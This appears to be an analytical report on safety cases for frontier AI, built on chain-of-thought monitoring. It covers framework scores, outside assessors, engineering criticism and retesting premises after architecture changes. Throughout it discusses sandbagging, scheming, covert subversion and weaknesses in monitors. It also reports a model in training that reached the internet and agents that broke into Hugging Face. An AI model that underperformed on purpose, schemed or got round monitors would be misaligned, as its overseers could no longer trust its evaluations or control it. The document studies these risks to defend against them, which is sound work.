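Julian Schulz's *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes an argument with two main claims: the model has no dangerous capabilities without a chain of thought, and a monitor can detect any dangerous capabilities that a chain of thought gives it. These claims rely on the premises of necessity and monitorability. Together they cover every case, since a dangerous task either requires written reasoning or doesn't.

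Schulz examines two ways the safety case's argument could fail. A model might reason in activations that never become text, or it might write text whose apparent meaning differs from the reasoning it carries out. He also set up prediction markets on technical milestones that would affect the safety case's feasibility, so that people could track confidence in its premises before a developer relied on them.

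GPT-6 Astra has weakened both claims, because it can do much more without written reasoning than its predecessor and its text reveals less when it is told to avoid detection. The claims also depend on each other, though their layout can hide this. Developers have to test the model's dangerous capabilities without a chain of thought to establish the first claim. If the model underperforms on purpose, it will look safe, and there may be no text in which a monitor could notice the decision. The first claim therefore also needs the premise that the model is trying its best, supported by evidence from outside its chain of thought.

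### Assumptions in research papers

Research papers seldom use a safety-case notation, but some list their premises clearly. Shah and colleagues' plan for Google DeepMind rests on five assumptions, and each affects what the plan contains:

- Developers will keep using the current paradigm for a while, so researchers can concentrate on methods for systems like today's.
- AI capabilities won't stop at the human level, so people will need help to supervise systems that outperform them.
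- Nobody knows when powerful systems will arrive, so developers need safety measures that they could put into practice quickly.
- AI may speed up AI research, so safety work may have to keep up with much faster progress.
- Capabilities won't make large sudden jumps as computing power and research effort increase, so tests on current systems can help developers prepare for the next ones.

Listing the consequences makes the assumptions more useful. If a new training method produced a sudden jump, a reader would know to trust tests on earlier systems less, though the argument for helping people supervise superhuman systems would still apply. But the last assumption would need to define "large" with a number before anyone could say in advance which result would refute it.

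*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, is an earlier example. The researchers wanted to know whether people could train models more capable than themselves. They couldn't test this directly, so they used a weak model in place of the people. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, and with an adjusted training method it reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

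Burns and colleagues then listed two disanalogies, or ways the experiment differs from the problem it stands for. First, a future model may imitate people's mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a weak model's, because pretraining on human text would teach it how people go wrong. Second, GPT-4's pretraining text probably contained examples of people doing similar tasks to those in the experiment, so the weak labels may only have drawn out abilities it already had. No such examples exist for tasks that people can't do.

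Both disanalogies are structural because they concern what a model learns in pretraining. Much like defeaters in a safety case, they give specific reasons why a good result might not carry over. A general warning that "results may not generalise to superhuman models" would give other researchers far less to test.

It also helps to separate premises from background. In 2024 Anthropic wrote hypothetical safety cases for a model at ASL-4, one of the higher levels in its safety policy. The scenario assumes that tests couldn't rule out that the model could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic notes that this assumption doesn't directly affect the safety cases and only gives readers a sense of the model's abilities. The scenario also assumes that tests couldn't rule out that the model could underperform on purpose or undermine monitoring. This second assumption affects the argument, because a developer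 in that position can't simply trust good test results.

### How much developers' safety frameworks reveal

After the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks describing how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed all twelve against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework received one of seven scores on each criterion, from 0% if it didn't mention the subject to 100% if it met the highest standard. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed the results.

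One criterion is whether a company states the assumptions its assurance processes depend on. These processes, which may include safety cases, are meant to provide positive evidence of safety, especially against loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 50% because its framework acknowledges that such processes depend on assumptions, for instance about how a model tends to behave. The framework doesn't state the assumptions behind any particular process. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

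This criterion falls under risk treatment, the part of the assessment that covers the measures a company takes to reduce risk. The table shows the scores for risk treatment and for the frameworks as a whole.

| Company | Risk treatment | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 38% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% |
| Meta | 20% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 28% | 18% |
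| Amazon | 23% | 18% |
| xAI | 5% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 8% | 11% |
| Naver | 8% | 10% |
| Cohere | 12% | 8% |

The median overall score is 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so closing much of the gap wouldn't require new research. Assumptions seem to be an exception, since even the best framework got only half marks for them.

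These scores measure what companies wrote, and Stelling and colleagues warn that actual practice may be better or worse. The assessors read only the frameworks, so a company that explains its assumptions in a technical report gets no credit. They scored whether a commitment was present, not its quality. Anthropic's scores are for a May 2025 version of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. SaferAI, where the assessors worked, had helped write G42's framework.

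Companies may have legal reasons to be vague. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Stating an assumption is probably less risky than making a promise, because a company that says its monitoring depends on readable reasoning hasn't promised that the reasoning will stay readable.

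### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI introduced safety cases for training after security incidents in 2026. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 20 a model in training got limited internet access from an isolated environment because someone had misconfigured part of the network. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A safety case for that training run would have assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet. That assumption, which concerned the network rather than the model's structure, was false.

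OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models develop complex new behaviour at each level of capability.

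The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the guidelines. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's chain of thought. Developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. They should also attack their own sandboxes, the isolated environments where models run, to find gaps before a model does.

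The first two guidelines protect structural premises. Hiding the chain of thought from graders avoids direct training pressure on it, and tracking whether models recognize tests helps developers judge how much to trust the results. But a reader can't tell from a rule alone which safety claims depend on it. An engineer who wanted to relax the rule about graders would need a record linking that rule to the company's reliance on monitoring.

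OpenAI has since made safety cases part of its research software. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that can halt research jobs. Researchers must link every job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. After the decision to stop a job, the model can produce output for at most another 35 seconds. Any safety case that relies on Control Room must therefore include the premise that the model can't do unacceptable harm in the time it takes to notice a problem plus those 35 seconds. Faster models would make this premise less likely to hold, even if Control Room worked perfectly.

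OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring because it is less certain of the model's alignment. As the model gets wider access, OpenAI depends more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. A doubtful premise about the model's character may therefore be tolerable during research but unacceptable in external deployment, a difference that a safety case would omit if it listed its premises without the stage each applies to.

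On November 30, OpenAI proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests measuring perplexity (how well a model predicts the next piece of text) alongside other evaluations. This fits Pachocki and colleagues' finding that better prediction can increase what a model does without written reasoning. Developers could use perplexity as a warning that the premise of necessity is weakening, but not to tell whether a monitor still works.

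In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi is unsure whether OpenAI's September guidelines would be enough, but thinks fully implementing them would be a huge improvement on current practice. Outsiders have little way of knowing how fully OpenAI has implemented them, which is one reason to bring in independent assessors.

### What outside assessors will check

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its safety work from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's assignment is the closest to testing a safety case, because it will assess four specific claims, quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

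- Training did not incentivise subversion.
- Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Subversion here means covertly working against the developer's intentions. The last claim is the monitorability premise, and the third depends on it. Suppose a model attempts subversion ten times and monitors have an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt. The chance that they catch none is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If they have a 90% chance of catching each attempt, the chance that they catch none is one in ten billion. A clean record of internal use is therefore strong evidence only if Apollo can first show that the monitors work.

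The second claim similarly depends on models behaving the same way when they recognise a test. The first depends on whether Apollo can tell what training rewarded. OpenAI will give Apollo access to training data and records of changes made during training, which should help Apollo assess the first claim. But rewards don't fully determine what a model learns, so even a perfect record of them wouldn't settle the other three claims.

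Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and plans to publish two reports that state their limitations and any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

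Critics say this falls far short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

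Von Arx's complaint matters particularly for premises nobody has listed. She says employees "help you find your blind spots". An assessor with a list of four claims and a set of training records can check what OpenAI wrote down, but someone who works on the monitors every day may know of a weakness that the safety case omits. As thezvi notes, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Several premises in its safety cases concern whether it does.

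### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the practice. They mainly object that AI safety cases usually justify a decision to deploy a finished model. In aviation, work on a safety case begins at the start of development and continues until the aircraft is retired. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of their design decisions, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

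This criticism applies directly to structural premises. Feakins and colleagues suggest that managers should consider the risks of a new architecture before building it, such as one that improves performance but makes a model's reasoning harder to read. If the safety case already recorded that monitoring depended on readable reasoning, the engineers proposing the change would know that it might weaken monitoring. If the developer wrote the safety case only before release, it would already have paid for training and would be under pressure to find another argument for the model's safety.

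OpenAI's guidelines partly answer the objection, since they apply during training. The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because engineers design an aircraft's parts for particular purposes, while nobody designs a language model's internal representations. Developers have to learn about them by testing. AI safety cases will probably always depend more on tests than aviation's do, which is a reason to start testing earlier, and Feakins and colleagues would presumably agree.

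They also find problems in how AI researchers use the notation. In one published template, evidence supports the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument in between. Readers therefore can't see why the evidence should be enough or what that step assumes. They also object to Clymer and colleagues' proposal for risk cases, because authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected them. This objection doesn't apply to the underlying idea of having someone look for missing premises, which can also be done with defeaters.

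In 2006, a Nimrod aircraft crashed, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but according to Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009), the people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years. Their work became a paperwork exercise, and the safety case failed to deal with the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft. Feakins and colleagues call this danger "paper safety". An AI developer could fall into it by assuming that a new model is safe because the previous one was, and then looking only for evidence that fits.

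Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that safety cases for AI are useful. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks they have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Both sides worry that a developer will decide a system is safe and then assemble the argument. Recording defeaters and leaving boxes empty makes this harder to hide, but it won't stop a developer that doesn't want to look for defeaters.

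Greenblatt has also argued that companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, which would show that the risk is very low, if powerful AI arrives soon. Such a case would need strong evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate, and wants to reduce this to 0.1%. The odds have to fall from 1 to 19 to 1 to 999, so the evidence must be about 53 times as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. Passing a test that every non-scheming model passes would be enough only if a scheming model passed it less than 2% of the time.

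Suppose the test relies on a structural premise that the developer is 90% confident in, and that a scheming model always passes if the premise is false. Even if the test is otherwise perfect, a scheming model has a 10% chance of passing. An honest model is then at most ten times as likely to pass as a scheming one, and the developer's estimate that the model is scheming can't fall below about 0.5%. Adding more tests that rely on the same premise won't lower this limit, as with monitors that share a premise.

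Buhl and colleagues suggest combining independent arguments. If the developer added an equally good test that relied on an independent premise, a scheming model would have only a 1% chance of passing both, and the estimate would fall to about 0.05%, well below the target.

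## What to retest when architecture or training changes

Evidence for a safety claim can stop applying when a system changes. For example, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the launch sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to software that had worked on Ariane 4. The software relied on the rocket's horizontal velocity staying below a limit, which Ariane 5 exceeded.

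### What the Ariane engineers recorded

Ariane 5 carried two identical units that measured its orientation and movement, one in use and one as a backup. Each ran a routine that aligned its sensors before launch. The routine had no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds because of a requirement from Ariane 4. It calculated a value that depended on horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold a number above 32,767.

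The value was too large on Ariane 5's path, so the unit reported an error and shut down. The backup had shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The engineers had considered this kind of error. They found seven variables that could cause it and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because the computer had a workload limit and they reasoned that these variables were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The project partners agreed to this, but the reasons weren't recorded in the code. The Inquiry Board concluded that the amount of documentation had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers, though nobody intended this.

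The unit's specification also omitted Ariane 5's planned path, as the partners had agreed, and the limits within which the software would work. The Board thought stating these limits should be mandatory for any mission-critical device.

The supplier could have exposed the fault on the ground by putting the unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals for an Ariane 5 flight. The project ran many simulations of complete flights, but with software in place of the two units. It had planned to include the real units, but dropped that plan in 1992. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted the technical reasons for this, but saw a definite risk in assuming that use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

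AI developers could easily make the same mistake by reusing a monitor because it worked on the last model. The backup unit also shows that redundancy helps little when both safeguards rely on the same assumption.

### From a change to the claims it affects

With a list of premises, a developer can respond to a change in five steps:

1. Detect the change.
2. Find the premises it touches.
3. Trace the claims that depend on those premises.
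4. Retest the premises.
5. Restore, narrow or withdraw each claim.

Engineers call the second and third steps change-impact analysis. Tim Kelly and John McDermid described a similar procedure in 2001 for safety cases written in Goal Structuring Notation. Engineers express the change as a challenge to one element of the argument, follow the links from that element to assess the damage, and then repair the argument. The links show only which claims the change could affect, so someone still has to judge which ones it does affect.

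The developer also has to decide how to treat a claim between the change and the retest. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found that the project had considered software correct until it was shown to be faulty, and recommended assuming it is faulty until it is shown to be correct. Applied to a structural premise, this means that after a change that affects the premise, the developer stops relying on it until a new test supports it.

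Some changes are hard to detect. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications use a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. The application's owner then can't freeze the version that the safety case describes, and may have to infer from measurements that something has changed.

### Safety performance indicators

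UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, uses safety performance indicators for this purpose. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if no accident has happened.

Chain-of-thought controllability would make a reasonable indicator of when to retest claims that rely on reading a model's reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that OpenAI measured it at 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026. If OpenAI had decided then to retest those claims once the figure passed 5%, the first later reading to trigger a retest would have been 16.1%, for GPT-5.6 Sol. The retest would have come one model before the change that alarmed people, provided OpenAI had measured controllability when it released Sol.

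The March figure comes from longer chains of thought than the later figures, and longer text is harder to control, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. An indicator needs to use a fixed length, because otherwise a developer could attribute a rise to shorter chains of thought. The March study's figures ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a claim that reasoning models have little control over their chains of thought was already too broad.

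The choice of indicator matters as much as the threshold. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra raised about half as many serious misalignment flags as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A developer who tracked only those flags would have seen an improvement while a premise that the monitoring relied on was weakening.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, a 2024 proposal, would use software to link such indicators to the safety case and help developers find and revise the parts that a new reading affects. Lee, Zhu and colleagues build on this idea by proposing one tool that updates the safety case after each round of design or testing, a second that an outside body uses to check the safety case, and a registry of approved versions that auditors can compare. This would make old evidence much easier to spot, but it works only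 for claims with a measurable indicator, and nobody has a live count of how often a deployed model deceives people without being caught.

### Claims with more than one supporting argument

Tracing a claim to its assumptions takes more care when several arguments support it. In 1986 the computer scientist Johan de Kleer published a method for this, called assumption-based truth maintenance. For each conclusion, a program stores every set of assumptions sufficient to establish it, excluding sets that contain unnecessary assumptions.

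Suppose premises P1 and P2 together support a claim, and P3 alone also supports it. The program records the sets {P1, P2} and {P3}. If P1 fails, the program rules out every set that contains P1, but {P3} still supports the claim. A claim with the sets {P1, P2} and {P1, P3} would lose both of its supporting arguments.

When one claim rests on others, the program can combine their sets. Suppose X has the sets {P1} and {P2}, and Y has the set {P3}. A claim that needs both X and Y then has the sets {P1, P3} and {P2, P3}. The program can therefore trace the effects of a failed premise through a safety case with many levels without anyone redoing the reasoning. It also records which assumptions can't all be true together, such as "every conversation passes through our monitor" and "customers run the model on their own computers".

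The method treats a claim as either supported or not, which hides a loss of confidence. If P1, P2 and P3 are independent and each has a probability of 0.9, the probability that at least one of the two arguments has true premises is

1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) × (1 − 0.9) = 0.981

Without P1, it is 0.9. The claim still stands, but the chance that neither argument holds has risen from 1.9% to 10%.

### An illustration: moving to a looped transformer

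The following example is an illustration, and all its figures are invented. A developer uses a model to write code inside the company. The model is a standard transformer with 60 layers and an opaque serial depth of 9,000. The developer plans to replace it with a looped transformer, which runs 40 layers four times for each token. The developer's safety case makes three claims:

- Claim A: The model can't put sabotaged code into customers' products.
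- Claim B: The deception probe misses no more than 2% of deceptive conversations.
- Claim C: A monitor catches at least 95% of the model's plans for sabotage before it acts.

An assumption register lists the premises, the claims that rest on each one, its latest test and what would trigger a new one.

| Premise | Claims | Latest test | Trigger for a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: The model's opaque serial depth is at most 10,000, the greatest depth at which tests have shown that it must write down a plan for sabotage | A, C | Calculated as 9,000 | Any change of architecture |
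| P2: A monitor recognises at least 95% of the sabotage plans that the model writes down | A, C | Recognised 390 of 400 | Any further training |
| P3: The model has no access to the code that customers run | A | Security audit in March | Any change to access rules |
| P4: At layer 20, the same direction marks all five kinds of deception that the developer tests | B | Passed all 20 tests | Any change to the weights |

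The looped model passes each token through 160 layers in total, compared with 60 before, so its depth is about 9,000 × 160/60 = 24,000, far above the limit in P1. The engineers can work this out from the design before any training.

| Claim | Sets of premises that support it | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| A | {P1, P2} and {P3} | Stands, on {P3} alone |
| B | {P4} | Needs a new measurement |
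| C | {P1, P2} | Lapses |

P2 also needs retesting, because the new model needs training. But every set that contains P2 also contains P1, which has failed, so retesting P2 wouldn't restore any claim yet. The developer should start with P4.

The model now runs layer 20 four times for each token, so that test could apply at four different points in the computation. Suppose the developer repeats the 20 tests at each point, and the model passes only at the third. Testing at four points makes a lucky pass more likely, so the developer should confirm the result on new transcripts. If it holds, the developer can fit a new probe at the third point, check its miss rate and restore claim B. The claim should now state the number of loops, because running the model for eight loops could change what happens in the third.

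To restore claim C, the developer has to find out whether the new model can plan sabotage without writing. If it can't, the developer can raise the limit in P1 to 24,000, retest P2 and restore the claim. If the model can plan sabotage without writing in 30% of the test cases, and writes only when it must, a monitor that still recognises 95% of written plans catches 0.95 × 0.7, or about 67%, of all plans. The developer could then reduce the claim to that figure, or withdraw it and look for a method that also uses the model's actions.

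Claim A needs rechecking, even though it looks the safest. The trigger for P3 covers only access rules, so someone following the register would not retest P3. But a more capable model might be able to break into systems it isn't permitted to use, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The developer should add an increase in hacking ability to the triggers for P3, especially now that claim A has no other support.

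### Which methods carry over to new architectures

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tested whether interpretability methods designed for transformers also work on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent architectures that keep a fixed-size compressed state instead of using attention.

The researchers tested three methods on recurrent models. The first steers the model with a vector calculated from pairs of contrasting prompts. The second, the tuned lens, converts the activations at each layer into a prediction of the model's output, which shows how the prediction develops. The third uses probes to recover correct answers from models trained to answer falsely in certain conditions, much as Mallen and colleagues did with their "quirky" models. Most of the methods worked, and the researchers could improve some of them by using the models' compressed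 state.

The results from recurrent models suggest that models store concepts as directions even without attention. But the researchers had to fit the vectors and probes to the new models. The results therefore support the claim that developers could build a probe for a recurrent model, but don't suggest that a probe built for a transformer would work on one.

The results for other methods and architectures are more mixed:

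| Method | New kind of model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, tuned lens and probes | Recurrent | Most of the techniques work after refitting |
| Decoding the model's state after each loop | Looped | Often gives a readable token, according to informal experiments on small models |
| Relying on low opaque serial depth | Diffusion | Depends on whether the data passed between steps is readable |

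Decoding works on some looped models, plausibly because a model trained to cope with different numbers of loops has to have a usable answer ready after each one. A monitor could log these intermediate answers, but a sequence of single tokens is much less informative than written reasoning, and it doesn't show why the model switched from one token to another.

The result of retesting a diffusion model depends on what counts as readable, as it did for DiffusionGemma. Listing only "diffusion model" as a trigger in the register would prompt the right test but wouldn't be enough to predict its result.

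### Withdrawing, repairing and restoring a claim

OpenAI has described a case in which it carried out most of this procedure. It built an internal model to work on its own for very long periods, and at first allowed only limited, monitored use within the company. During that use, it saw unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed. It paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the behaviour, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access with continued monitoring.

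The premise that failed was about the evaluations OpenAI relied on, which could miss problems in a model that works for much longer. A register of premises about the model's internals would not have revealed this, and OpenAI noticed only because it was watching the model in use. The failure is also a reason to treat a restored claim more cautiously than an untouched one. The new evaluations cover the behaviour OpenAI saw, but a model that works for even longer may behave badly in other ways.

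Developers may sometimes be able to make the premise hold again. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose an extra training stage that rewards a model for writing a chain of thought that is informative about its own output. They measure how informative it is with mutual information, which is how much reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. The mutual information is one bit if its reasoning always reveals which answer is coming, and zero if it writes the same empty sentence whatever the answer.

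The method improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose chains of thought had become harder to monitor through compression, training against a monitor, and fine-tuning on synthetic documents. It needs no labels or monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor's criteria.

A developer who used this method would still need to retest the premise afterwards. Text can be informative about what the model will do without giving the model's reasons, and a model may lose monitorability in ways these three cases don't cover. The method also rewards what the model writes in its chain of thought, so a developer with a rule against training pressure on that text, like the one in OpenAI's guidelines, would have to decide whether to make an exception. If it did, it would need to recheck every claim that cites the rule.

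### Setting triggers in advance

Developers should choose what will trigger a retest before they spend money training the new model, because afterward they will have more reason to dismiss a change as too small to matter. They can check an architectural trigger, such as opaque serial depth, at the design stage, but they need a trained model to measure an indicator such as controllability.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed on 22 November that the whole industry adopt such a trigger. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

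Pachocki measures the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, using natural logarithms. The Free Press Journal lists the scores at which OpenAI says new abilities appeared, measured on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. The middle column gives the constant probability that would produce each score.

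| Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 (expected) | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki stresses that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more abilities to appear in the next range but doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. Developers can't write tests for abilities they haven't thought of, which is a good argument for a trigger that doesn't require them to name the danger first. For example, they can decide to stop and check their premises when the score reaches 0.70.

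PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki's proposal set no first limit and no date. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign in his post that any other developer had agreed to it. Microsoft has since reported a score of 0.819 for one of its base models, using OpenAI's test data and tokenization method. In a statement quoted by thezvi, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, supports sharing the scores but doesn't commit the company to a limit.

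Most comparisons between companies would be harder, because developers use different test data and split text into tokens differently. Suleyman suggests measuring bits per byte instead, which would reduce the tokenization problem. Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Near that minimum, a small improvement in the score could mean a large increase in ability, so evenly spaced limits might become too loose.

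Perplexity measures only pretraining, which is a more serious problem for structural premises. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they are almost three years apart and reasoning models arrived in between. A perplexity limit would have missed that change, and it would also miss an increase in controllability caused by reinforcement learning. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" is therefore important. For claims that rely on written reasoning, those measurements would have to include opaque serial depth, controllability and what the model can do without a chain of thought.

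The milestone also needs a definition. Almost any new tool could be called "a successor to chain-of-thought monitors", so a company that wanted to continue could declare that it had one. A testable definition might require the new monitor to catch at least 95% of sandbagged answers from a model that is trying to avoid detection, with few false alarms. In OpenAI's tests, a monitor that read only Astra's chain of thought fell far short of that.

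### When models change faster than anyone can retest

One objection to retesting every premise is that a newer model may appear before researchers finish. Developers release models every few months and change them more often than that during training.

Tracing dependencies removes much of the retesting. In a hypothetical example, a developer's register has 40 premises, each retest takes three days, and two teams share the work. Retesting everything takes 60 days. If a change affects 12 premises but only four are essential to a claim the developer still needs, retesting those four takes six days. Developers can also automate some tests, such as refitting a probe, and calculate opaque serial depth before training starts.

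A developer that runs out of time can also rely on fewer claims. In the looped-transformer example, claim A survived the change, so the developer could use the new model inside the company while it retested the rest, provided P3 still held. The developer could also build in a margin, as Buhl and colleagues do in a safety case that allows for a set amount of further training. Either way, an overdue retest limits how people use the model. Without a register, the old claims would probably carry over, as they did from Ariane 4.

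But the objection is partly right. Some tests can't be made much faster. OpenAI found the problems with its long-running model only by watching it in use, and watching a model designed to work for very long periods takes a long time. Pachocki also expects methods for auditing alignment to degrade further as models get better at noticing when someone is evaluating or training them. He thinks AI could help produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that its help with alignment and monitoring will be enough to keep up.

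If Pachocki is right, the essential retests alone will take longer than the time between changes, so better record-keeping won't solve the problem. The developer then has to make fewer changes or use its models for fewer tasks. A company that does this alone risks falling behind its competitors, which is why he wants developers to adopt the limits together.
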